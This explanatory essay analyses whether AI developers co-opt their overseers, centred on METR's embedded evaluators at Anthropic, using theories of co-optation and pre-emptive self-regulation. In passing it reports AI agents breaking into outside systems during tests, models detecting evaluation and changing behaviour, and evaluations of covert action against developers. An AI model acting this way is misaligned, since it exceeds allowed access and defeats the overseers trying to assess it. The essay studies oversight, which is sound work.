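# Co-optation and accommodation of oversight by AI developers

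## What is co-optation, and who oversees AI developers?

Co-optation is the practice of bringing critics or overseers into an organisation's structures so that they pose less of a threat while the organisation keeps control. An arrangement at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, shows how the question of co-optation arises in the AI industry. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, work laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The researchers assess Anthropic's models and safety practices and publish their findings. Anthropic chose METR as the evaluator and can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but it cannot veto the findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access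 in AI safety push*.

Researchers in this position are embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, documents or staff. Whether Anthropic has co-opted them depends on both halves of the definition. It would be co-optation if METR's researchers held back criticism that they would have published from outside, and Anthropic went on deciding what to train and release just as before. The word would not fit if the access let them find faults that no outsider could have found, and Anthropic changed its plans as a result. METR's earlier record with the company is some evidence against co-optation. In a May 2026 review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that offered little evidence about the overall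 risk. However, that review predates the desks and laptops, so it is a weak guide to what METR will write from inside.

The sociologist Philip Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. Formal co-optation gives outsiders a visible role but no power, while informal co-optation gives powerful outsiders real influence over decisions without publicizing it.

### Related terms

Managed accommodation means that a firm makes concessions to oversight but keeps control of their scope, timing and terms. The term is a descriptive label, not the name of an established theory. It is broader than co-optation because nobody has to join anything. A company that publishes a safety report on a date and in a form of its own choosing is also accommodating its critics. The METR arrangement partly fits this description. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent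 reviews*, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and one source said that its position had softened by 8 October. Describing a concession this way does not settle whether it is worth having, since terms that a company sets for its own convenience may still give the public new information.

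Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Its distinguishing feature is that it targets public rules and the authorities that apply them. METR makes no rules, so Anthropic could not capture it in this sense. It would be capture if Anthropic pressed a government to make the METR arrangement the legal standard for the whole industry, and that standard served developers better than the public. Co-optation can lead to capture when the co-opted overseer is a public body.

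When a company lobbies, it argues its case to lawmakers from outside, as any interest group may, and the overseer stays separate from the company. Anthropic lobbied in 2026 by sharing a draft bill with Congress. The bill, which later leaked, would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the newsletter writer thezvi. When a company resists oversight openly, it refuses evaluators entry or fights a regulator in court, and everyone can see the conflict.

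Ordinary compliance differs from all of these because the law sets the terms. A firm must submit evidence to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a medical device that contains AI, and the agency can later order changes or withdraw its permission. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and rated the FDA's accountability regime as strong, though the ratings are one author's judgment. Compliance can also be symbolic, when a firm adopts policies, committees or documents that look like compliance but don't change its decisions.

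Competition lawyers use "co-opting" for something firms do to market rivals rather than to overseers. *Coopting Disruption*, by Mark Lemley and Matthew Wansley, describes how dominant technology firms absorb or neutralise young companies that might have displaced them.

### Overseers in late 2026

An overseer is anyone whose task is to check a developer from outside its management. The developers that matter most here are the incumbents, the companies that already lead in building and selling the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

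By October 2026, the US Congress had passed no law requiring independent reviews of these models. The federal government relied on a voluntary commitment, a public promise about safety that no law compels a company to make. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord gives no clear instructions on how the reviews should work, as the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна noted in *Контроль замість безпеки*.

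The states have gone further. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and in the autumn the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The European Union's AI Act covers AI systems at every level of risk, and the European AI Office supervises the general-purpose models that many other products run on. A code of practice under the Act gives the developers of those models more detailed guidance.

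Government testing institutes examine models but do not regulate them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before release, by agreement with the developers. The United States has a counterpart within its federal standards agency, NIST.

Independent evaluators do similar work without a government's backing. Some are nonprofits, such as METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk. Others are businesses, such as Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI signed agreements in the autumn with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an inspector's because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will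 publish what it discovers. Developers also advise on how such work should be done. In May 2026, OpenAI published recommendations on the design of evaluations in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*.

Industry bodies are associations that the developers set up and pay for. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety research and practices.

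Company boards stand above management and can overrule it. A trial involving OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, revealed that the board's safety and security committee had used its powers. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), said it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure, called this encouraging but noted that Kolter's account didn't include when or why the requests were made. It also doubts that the nonprofit meant to supervise OpenAI's business is acting as independently as intended in the company's restructuring agreements.

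Staff often know of problems before anyone outside does, and campaigners can make those problems harder for developers to ignore. Whether staff speak depends partly on their contracts. In May 2024 OpenAI removed clauses that had required employees to stay silent and had let the company revoke stock options already granted, according to a statement by Altman reported in The Decoder. By October 2026, more than 200 outside scientists and researchers had signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation, according to РБК-Україна.

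These groups overlap. METR, a small organisation, discloses on its site that it gives technical assistance to the European AI Office under a contract and receives funding from Britain's AI Security Institute. It now also works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, examining two companies that both the European regulator and the British government institute watch.

### Why pressure rose in 2026

AI agents are systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, and in 2026 agents from several developers entered outside systems without permission. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by Claude models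 at three organisations, also during tests. Further admissions followed across the industry, including one about an Australian government website, and ITPro traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI systems. In his suit against OpenAI, Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth before safety. Anthropic at first told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked back that position, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduced.

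The incidents changed what the companies were willing to offer. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let embedded evaluators in, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incidents to the US Senate on 30 September, according to METR's *Updates*. When OpenAI named its four evaluators, it said that the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro interpreted this as an admission by OpenAI that political pressure had forced it to act. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of unreleased models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. In 2026, the companies added longer access, from inside, to the training and monitoring of models as well as to the models themselves.

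### What an overseer needs

The political scientist Mark Bovens set out three conditions for holding anyone to account, which Rost applies to AI. The overseer must be able to observe the conduct in question, to make the actor justify it before a competent body, and to impose consequences if the justification fails. In practice, an AI overseer needs information, money, and the power to impose consequences. Bovens doesn't list money, but somebody has to pay for the observers and the computers they use to run tests. An overseer can come to depend on the developer for any of these three resources.

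Information is the hardest to get elsewhere, because only the developer has the unreleased models, training records and internal test results. Outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which makes their evaluations less rigorous. The law does not solve this problem even where it addresses it. For example, the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

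Developers have a serious reason to withhold some of this material, which could help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic makes this argument in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and presents deep access for a few evaluators as the way around the problem. But a trade secret can also be the best evidence of a risk. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for them. METR was free to disclose the redactions and did, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to take METR's word for what it showed.

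Full access would not remove evaluators' dependence on developers either. Recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, as Rost points out. Even an evaluator with every file may therefore not see how a model normally behaves, and would then need the developer's help to find out how it behaves outside tests.

Money is a more familiar source of dependence. An evaluator that relies on fees from the companies it examines has a reason to keep them happy, because they can hire someone else next time. METR has tried to avoid this. It says it runs on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR also takes no compensation for its evaluations. METR does use large quantities of free tokens, the units in which developers meter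 and sell the use of their models. This subsidy is probably not decisive. METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and could presumably buy much of its access to public models, though no amount of money would buy it access to a model that a developer has not released.

Overseers differ in their power to impose consequences. A regulator can fine a company or keep a product off the market, a court can order the company to change its conduct, and a board committee can ask for a delay. An evaluator can only publish and hope that others act. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published a month before METR's researchers received their laptops, argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. The newsletter also argued that METR had too few staff for the task and that its social ties to people at AI companies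 would disqualify an accountant.

The criticism is right about formal authority. Anthropic chose to let METR in, and no law mentioned in the arrangement would stop it from ending the access. But doing so would have consequences for Anthropic, because METR could tell the public and the Senate that it had lost its access, at a time when both were already asking about break-ins. How serious those consequences would be depends on whether anyone with legal power takes notice.

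Legal power can itself depend on the developers if they help write the law that grants it. In the list of criticisms that thezvi reproduced, Calvin objected that Anthropic's draft bill, despite some good provisions, seemed to set a very high bar for the executive branch to block the development or deployment of an AI system. Under such a law, an agency with ample funds and well-informed staff might still be unable to stop a release.

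Having plenty of one resource does little to make up for lacking another. A state attorney general can use public money to sue a developer, but needs disclosures, leaks or subpoenas to learn what happened inside the company. METR's researchers have close access to the evidence, but they depend on donations, and Anthropic doesn't have to follow their recommendations.

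## How does co-optation work, according to political science?

Scholars studied bargains like the one between METR and Anthropic long before anyone sold AI models. Most of their cases come from government, such as a federal agency that needed farmers' goodwill or a dictator who gave opponents seats in parliament. Parts of these theories do not fit companies, which lack some of a government's powers.

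### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

Selznick developed his account of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), after fieldwork at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Congress created the TVA in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity, make fertiliser and develop a poor region spanning parts of seven southern states. A new federal body could easily have looked like an intruder there, so its leaders adopted what they called a grass-roots policy of working through institutions that already existed in the valley.

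In farming, those institutions were the land-grant colleges, public universities that taught agriculture and employed advisers in each county. The TVA supplied the fertiliser, and the county advisers ran the programme that tested it on local farms. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which prosperous farmers had the most influence.

Selznick defined co-optation as bringing new elements into an organisation's leadership or policy-making structure to avert a threat to its stability or existence. The response depends on which of two forms the threat takes. An organisation that lacks legitimacy uses formal co-optation, sharing responsibility for its work but not control over it. Selznick classed the TVA's local farmers' associations as formal co-optation because their members helped administer the programme while the county advisers and the agency kept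 control.

An organisation uses informal co-optation to respond to people who already have the power to harm it. It keeps quiet about their influence because admitting it would weaken its claim to be in charge. The land-grant colleges had this kind of influence in the TVA.

The colleges' influence changed the agency. Officials in its agricultural department defended the colleges' interests, and Selznick traced several of the TVA's policies to them. The agency sided with the colleges against rival federal bodies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers. It also retreated from a plan to keep a wide belt of land around its reservoirs in public ownership. The TVA gave up some of its aims, but it gained allies who defended it politically and whose support benefited its electricity programme.

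*Power Plays*, a later history that reanalyzes the TVA's creation and early years and re-examines Selznick's book, gives more weight to open struggle. It explains the agency's development through New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". If that is right, some of the changes that Selznick attributed to co-optation may have happened because one side won an open fight.

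Both forms of co-optation can occur in a company, because they require only an organisation with something to protect. In a 1979 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, John Kotter and Leonard Schlesinger described how managers use the formal version on employees who resist a change. Managers give someone the group respects a desirable role in designing the change, because they want that person's endorsement, not their advice. An AI developer that set up a safety advisory board and ignored it would be doing the same to outside critics. Informal co-optation requires an outsider with real power over the company, such as a government that could block a release, so an evaluator that can only publish its findings has less to bargain with.

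Selznick's view of the result is harder to apply to companies. He saw the TVA's change of course as a loss because a public agency was abandoning public aims. If an overseer gained enough influence inside an AI company to change its plans, the company would also be departing from its original aims, but that may be what the public wanted from oversight. Whether the change benefits the public depends largely on whose interests the overseer brings in, as the land-grant colleges brought in those of prosperous farmers at the TVA.

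Influence can also shift because the newcomer has skills the organisation lacks. *New Organizational Leadership* applies Selznick's insight to states and international organisations whose stretched resources lead them to bring in campaign groups and private standard setters. These arrangements can move leadership from one organisation to another without anyone intending it. In AI, a developer could come to rely on an evaluator's judgment, or a public body on a developer's.

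### Gamson's four outcomes

The sociologist William Gamson looked for patterns across many cases. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied a sample of 53 groups that had challenged powerful opponents in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He wanted to know whether each group gained acceptance, meaning that its opponent came to treat it as a legitimate representative of its constituency, for example by consulting it, negotiating with it or including it in its own organisation. He also wanted to know whether the constituency gained the new advantages that the group had sought. The combinations give four outcomes:

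| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response (20 groups) | Co-optation (5 groups) |
| **No acceptance** | Pre-emption (6 groups) | Collapse (22 groups) |

Gamson uses "co-optation" for an outcome in which a group gets access but its constituency gets nothing, whether or not the opponent planned it. He uses "pre-emption" for cases where the constituency benefits but the opponent never recognises the group. This sense of the term differs from pre-emption by self-regulation, in which a company offers enough voluntary restraint that its critics no longer think a binding law is worth fighting for.

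Co-optation was the rarest outcome in Gamson's sample. Of the 25 groups that gained acceptance, 20 also won new advantages, compared with only 6 of the 28 groups that didn't gain acceptance. This is a reason to doubt that accepting critics usually neutralises them, but it doesn't show that acceptance causes success, since a group strong enough to frighten its opponent might win both. The sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data in 1980 and concluded that the groups' organisation and tactics mattered less than national crises. His finding may be relevant to AI, because Anthropic promised to admit evaluators after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, and the company might offer less once public attention has moved on.

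METR's arrangement with Anthropic fits the table only loosely, because Gamson studied groups that tried to mobilise a constituency and METR doesn't organise anyone. But there is a wider campaign for independent testing of AI models, meant to benefit the people whom an unsafe model could harm. Anthropic has accepted METR as a legitimate evaluator. The new advantage would be a safer decision about what to train or release, which access alone doesn't provide. Until METR's work leads to such a decision, the case belongs provisionally in the co-optation cell.

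Suppose METR found the monitoring of a new model inadequate, and Anthropic postponed a planned release to fix it. A dated record of the original plan, the finding and the delay would move the case to full response. If Anthropic later ended METR's access but kept the better monitoring, the case would move to pre-emption, or to collapse if it dropped the better monitoring too. A year in which Anthropic changed nothing in response to METR would be harder to interpret, since METR might have found nothing that needed changing. The clearest evidence of co-optation would be a serious fault that METR reported and Anthropic did not fix.

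### Why dictators give their opponents seats

Research on dictatorships helps explain why a powerful organisation would let a challenger in. Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski, in *Cooperation, Cooptation, and Rebellion under Dictatorships* (2006), consider a ruler who needs people to cooperate and not rebel. A ruler who faces a weak opposition and needs little cooperation need not offer much. As the opposition grows stronger, the ruler has to offer more, either through policy changes or through rents, which are private benefits such as salaries, contracts and official posts.

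A legislature is a convenient place for this exchange. Opponents can state their demands there without appearing to rebel, the two sides can bargain out of public view, and the ruler can control who takes part. Opponents who accept a seat have something to lose if the regime falls. In a second article, published in 2007, Gandhi and Przeworski found that autocrats whose institutions were too limited for the threat they faced tended to lose power sooner. *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control*, a dissertation on parties under dictatorship, similarly found that co-optation through political appointments reduced parties' mobilisation.

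The ruler may break such a bargain. In a study of how states respond to dissent, Cuttner (2015) notes that two sides can end up in conflict even when a workable deal exists, because neither can credibly commit to keeping it. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examines this problem in dictatorships, where no independent authority can enforce agreements between the ruler and the ruler's allies. The allies' main way to punish the ruler is removal, which is dangerous to attempt, so they need to know whether the ruler is cheating them.

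Institutions can make the ruler's promises more believable by providing that information. If a council or party meets regularly and follows fixed rules, allies can notice early when the ruler takes more than the agreed share, and a misunderstanding is less likely to end in a coup. But this works only while the allies are strong enough to act on what they learn. Once a ruler is too powerful to remove, the meetings can continue without restraining him. Svolik also explained that ruling parties tie members to the regime by demanding hard work early in a career and rewarding it with better posts later. Members who have already done that work want the party to survive so they can receive the rewards.

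An AI company can offer its own versions of rents, including free use of its models, prestige and the prospect of a job. It can't imprison a critic who turns them down, and in a democracy it can't stop critics from organising.

Unlike dictators, companies can also make promises that a court can enforce. A developer could sign a contract that gives an evaluator the right to publish, and to sue if the company interferes, or it could support a law that guarantees access. A developer that leaves its promise unenforceable has therefore chosen to do so. As long as the promise stays voluntary, Svolik's reasoning applies, and the evaluator has to be able to detect a breach and respond to it. METR can see what Anthropic redacts, so it would probably notice if the company stretched the agreed categories of redaction, but it could respond only by protesting in public.

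### Movements and companies

An organisation can absorb its critics without a ruler's power if it has something they need. Patrick Coy and Timothy Hedeen studied such a case in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005). Activists in the United States began setting up community mediation in the late 1970s because they found the courts costly, slow and unresponsive. They wanted volunteers to help people settle disputes under local control. But mediation centres needed cases and money, and the courts could supply both. The courts also adopted mediation for their own purposes, and some ordered people into a process that the activists had meant to be voluntary.

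Coy and Hedeen divided this history into four stages, each with several steps. They also distinguished degrees and dimensions of co-optation, so that a centre could lose control over which cases it heard but keep its volunteers and its ties to the neighbourhood. They considered the dilemmas individual mediators faced as well. A centre that refused court referrals might have stayed truer to its principles but helped fewer people. Coy and Hedeen based their model on one movement and suggested only that scholars might find all or part of it useful for others.

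Demands for accountability can also push a campaign group towards co-optation. In *Corporations and NGOs* (2012), Dorothea Baur and Hans Peter Schmitz examined partnerships between companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Companies wanted partners who could improve their reputation for social responsibility, while charity watchdogs scrutinised how NGOs spent their money. Under both pressures, an NGO may pay more attention to its funders and partners than to the people it exists to help. Baur and Schmitz wanted NGOs to answer more to those people, even if this strained their relations with companies. Similarly, AI evaluators could deliver every report on time and satisfy both the developer and their donors, but do little for the public.

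The fair-trade coffee movement, described in Daniel Jaffee's *Weak Coffee* (2012), shows what can happen when a company's business becomes valuable to the body that certifies it. Fair trade was meant to give small farmers better terms than the ordinary market did. The American certifier, TransFair USA, earned fees on the volume of coffee sold under its label, so a single large buyer could be worth more to it than many small, committed ones. Large companies such as Starbucks could certify a small part of their coffee and benefit from being associated with fair trade. Some roasters that sold only fair-trade coffee left the system in protest. In 2011 the certifier, by then called Fair Trade USA, announced that it would leave the international fair-trade body, and it later certified coffee from large plantations, which the movement had excluded.

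Starbucks had no authority over TransFair and didn't need any, since TransFair had its own reasons to want large customers. Sales to big companies did benefit farmers by letting more of them sell at fair-trade prices. In Gamson's terms, the case falls somewhere between co-optation and full response, depending on whether the movement aimed to sell more certified coffee or to change how the coffee trade worked.

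### How a critic loses independence, step by step

These studies suggest a common sequence, although no single author sets out all of it and real cases may skip a step or stop halfway. First, the organisation selects a moderate critic. Cuttner points out that a state trying to stay in power can't accommodate a group that demands a complete change of regime, because there is little to compromise on. Similarly, an AI developer has little to compromise on with campaigners who want it to stop training its most capable models, but it can find common ground with evaluators who want better tests. The developer may choose the evaluators in good faith, but the critics it includes are then people willing to work with it while the training continues.

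The critic then becomes dependent on the developer. An evaluator with access to unreleased models will plan research around them and hire people who know how to study them. Donors may give money because the access makes the work look important. After a year or two, losing access would disrupt the whole organisation, even if the developer had never paid it anything.

Daily work also leads people to share a vocabulary, usually the larger organisation's. For example, a developer's safety policy might define a dangerous capability and set a threshold for it. An evaluator who spends months checking whether models cross that threshold may become very good at the task but spend less time asking whether the threshold is right. Outsiders may find the resulting reports rigorous without noticing that the company chose the test criteria.

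Including part of a movement often splits it. Critics who remain outside may begin to distrust former allies who now use the company's terms, and some become more radical. The company can then present the insiders as the reasonable critics and ignore everyone else. SE Gyges's criticism of METR's independence shows that AI's critics already disagree about the insiders. That disagreement isn't by itself evidence of co-optation, since outsiders who criticise an evaluator may be doing useful oversight.

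By the end of the sequence, the critic finds it hard to leave, because it would lose the access its work depends on and has fewer allies outside to return to. If the company knows this, a threat to walk out loses much of its force. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, write that absorbed critics eventually no longer appear credible or independent, so they lose their legitimacy and become politically irrelevant.

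Nobody in this sequence has to be dishonest, so "co-opted" is a harsh word for the people involved. Some scholars object that the term passes moral judgment on activists in ways that have little to do with their experience. Guevara Fino (2025), in *The inner struggle*, replies that moral questions are part of that experience, because activists care about acting like the kind of person they aspire to be. An evaluator inside an AI company may well ask themselves whether they are acting like that kind of person. Their answer could be an early warning, but people can also feel true to their principles while losing their influence, so an outsider needs other evidence as well.

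### When cooperation gives critics influence

Markus Holdo, in *Participatory Spaces Under Urban Capitalism* (2024), challenges the assumption that working with the powerful must end in co-optation. His main case is Rosario, Argentina's third-largest city. At the start of the 2000s, a financial crisis pushed half the country's population into poverty. One member of Rosario's municipal staff recalled that they were "hiding under their desks" amid the protests. The city government responded with participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money.

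Holdo acknowledges that Rosario's leaders were trying to regain trust. He accepts that residents faced a dilemma, since taking part might prop up an unjust system and refusing would waste a rare chance to make a difference. He also notes that participation has spread to thousands of cities, with support from institutions such as the World Bank, but citizens don't seem to have gained more power over the decisions that shape their lives. Still, he argues that participation can become a source of power under certain conditions. Residents who keep taking part gradually build shared norms and a common sense of purpose, which they can use to demand recognition and change.

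Holdo finds a similar pattern in larger movements. The American civil rights movement and the workers' movements of northern Europe combined confrontation with strategic cooperation, and they drew on practices and institutions that had taken decades to build. When an opportunity came, they used the trust and recognition they had accumulated to push for change.

Holdo argues that even self-interested elites can have reasons not to co-opt their critics. He uses the language of rational choice theory, which assumes that everyone pursues their own interests, although he doesn't accept its picture of politics. A government gains legitimacy when independent citizens choose to work with it, and legitimacy gives it more freedom to pursue its agenda. If it controls those citizens too tightly, their cooperation no longer gives it legitimacy. Holdo and Bengtsson call the alternative to co-optation "mutually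 assured autonomy", a form of cooperation in which each side respects the other's independence.

Holdo had applied this reasoning to city budgets in *Reasons of Power*. Governments often co-opt participants in budgeting, and earlier researchers had attributed the exceptions to the ideology of those in office or the strength of the movements demanding participation. Holdo added another explanation, the political elite's own interest in having participants who were independent of the government. In *Power Games*, Holdo (2020) extended the argument to three phases of dealings between elites and movements: preparation, the setting of terms, and confrontation. In each phase, elites choose between co-optation and conditional cooperation depending on whether legitimacy seems useful for their goals. An elite that cooperated in one phase could therefore turn to co-optation in a later one if legitimacy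 no longer seemed useful.

This reasoning applies to AI companies better than much of the theory of dictatorship does. Anthropic gains little from METR's presence if the public thinks METR will approve anything, so Anthropic has a selfish reason to tolerate criticism. The more people distrust a developer, the more valuable an independent evaluator's approval becomes to it, which gives the evaluator bargaining power. But if distrust grows so strong that people stop believing the evaluator too, its approval is worth much less and its bargaining power falls.

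However, the developer only needs its evaluator to look independent, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is. Residents of Rosario could see whether the city had built what they voted for, but readers of an evaluation can't check evidence that the developer has redacted. An evaluator could therefore lose some of its independence before its reputation suffered.

Time is another difficulty. Holdo describes participation as slow, often frustrating work, with small gains that add up over years. The movements he cites built their strength over decades, sometimes generations. AI developers release new models every few months, so an evaluator that builds influence gradually will see many release decisions made before it can change one.

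## Why do firms offer oversight before the law requires it?

Holdo argues that elites who tolerate independent critics do so because they want legitimacy. Economists who study self-regulation usually start from a cost that a company wants to avoid. If a law seems likely, the company may be able to prevent it by voluntarily doing part of what the law would require.

### A model of pre-emption

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats a campaign for a new law like a competitor's entry into a market. Both are expensive, so people organise and lobby for a law only if they expect it to be worth the expense and effort. Companies can therefore deter a campaign by restraining themselves enough beforehand that it no longer seems worthwhile.

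A company that wants to deter a campaign for legislation makes the public better off in advance, so that the law would add less benefit. This is a kinder form of deterrence than in an ordinary market, where a company might build so much capacity that a new competitor would lose money.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of safety is worth 10 to the public and costs the company 5. A law would require 10 units, and winning it would cost the public 40. The public would gain safety worth 100, or 60 after the cost of the campaign, and the company would pay 50.

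Now suppose the company volunteers 6 units. The public already has safety worth 60. A law would add only the remaining 4 units, worth 40, and the campaign would still cost 40, so nobody has a reason to start one. The public is as well off as it would have been after campaigning for the law, and the company pays 30 instead of 50.

The result changes if the company promises 6 units but delivers 3, and nobody outside can tell. The public still doesn't campaign, because it thinks it has 6. If it knew it had only 3, it would campaign for the law, because the 7 units the law would add are worth 70 and the campaign costs 40.

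| | Units of safety | Public's net benefit | Company's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The public wins a law** | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| **The company volunteers 6 and delivers 6** | 6 | 60 | 30 |
| **The company promises 6 and secretly delivers 3** | 3 | 30 | 15 |

In this example, the public lost 30 because delivery went unverified, not because the firm volunteered. It would be worth paying an inspector up to 30 to reveal the shortfall.

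A company can offer less oversight when the threat of a law is weaker. If a campaign for the law cost the public only 20, the company would have to volunteer 8 units to prevent it. If the campaign cost 40 and had only an even chance of success, 2 units would be enough. The law would then add 8 units worth 80, and an even chance of gaining 80 is worth 40, the cost of the campaign.

Maxwell and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in data on toxic chemical releases. They used conservation group membership to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced releases when the threat increased. This supports the model, though a rise in membership could also mean that customers and neighbours cared more about pollution, which would give companies other reasons to clean up.

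The example doesn't account for changes over time. A law stays in force until someone repeals it, but a company can drop a voluntary measure once public attention has moved on, and the public would then have to pay for a second campaign. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models how regulators, activists and companies interact over time, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

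### Do voluntary measures reduce support for laws?

The model assumes that people want a law less when companies have already acted. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, with experiments on how three groups that demand environmental regulation (voters, activists and government officials) responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Audubon, a bird conservation organisation, helped with the study of activists.

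Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. One of the researchers, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), the university's business school, described the strategy as a signal meant to convince citizens, activists and politicians that companies are solving the problem themselves and that onerous regulation is unnecessary.

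By contrast, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies in which companies' announcements of changes to their practices could increase public support for legislation requiring those changes, although the effect depended on people's political orientation. One possible reason is that an announcement alerts people to a problem they hadn't thought needed a law.

These findings may be compatible, because the researchers asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than the companies' own programmes, whereas the other studies concerned laws that would make the companies' practices compulsory. If both results carry over to AI, a developer that admits outside evaluators could increase support for a law requiring evaluators and reduce support for something tougher, such as requiring a licence to train large models. But it is very uncertain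 whether they carry over. Unlike the public now, the participants had not spent a summer reading about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, and a change in attitudes might not change votes in Congress.

### Other motives

Pre-emption is only one explanation for voluntary restraint. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* says that American companies' sudden enthusiasm for protecting the environment seemed strange, "if not downright suspicious", but it also offers innocent explanations. For example, pollution might be a symptom of inefficient production, so that reducing it also reduced costs. Similarly, better controls may make an AI agent a better product, since few customers want one that breaks into systems they never asked it to touch.

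A less innocent motive is to raise rivals' costs, an idea the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman developed in the 1980s. Suppose an annual safety audit costs $5 million whatever the developer's size. A developer with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while one with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. The larger developer might therefore support a law that requires audits, even though it would pay for one too. The strategy works only if the law, or at least customers, require the audit, because a voluntary promise burdens only the companies that make it.

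A company may also want a law that binds its competitors as well as itself. It might prefer to test a model for another three months but fear that a competitor will release one first. If every developer reasons this way, they may all test less than any of them would like. A common rule would let them slow down together, if someone could catch and punish developers that broke it. This motive is easy to confuse with raising rivals' costs, since both lead a company to ask for regulation. But a company that wants to slow an equal competitor does not need a rule that also burdens small firms.

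A company's reputation, which is similar to legitimacy in Holdo's argument, matters to customers, investors and employees. Liability gives a company mixed incentives. Evidence that it followed recognised safety practices will help its defence in a negligence suit, but an evaluator's report can hurt the company if it shows that managers knew about a fault and did nothing.

Finally, the people who run a company may sincerely worry about what they are building. Outsiders can't observe that worry directly. The best evidence of it would be a company giving up something valuable when no law, customer or competitor forced it to.

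### From the break-ins to the White House

The federal government had chosen voluntary oversight before the break-ins of July 2026. An executive order of 2 June let it review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their launch. In late July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted edits to a draft of the framework for these reviews, which covered all three companies, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). In early August the administration announced that the framework was finished but didn't disclose its contents.

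The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made voluntary review look less adequate. Employees wrote a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which companies endorsed. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days later, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, it set out three steps: the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and then OpenAI promised, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

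The industry was divided. The chief executives of Nvidia and Meta, Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, played down fears of runaway AI and emphasised each company's responsibility for its own products, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The threat of a binding law grew and then faded in Congress within about two weeks. On 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington.

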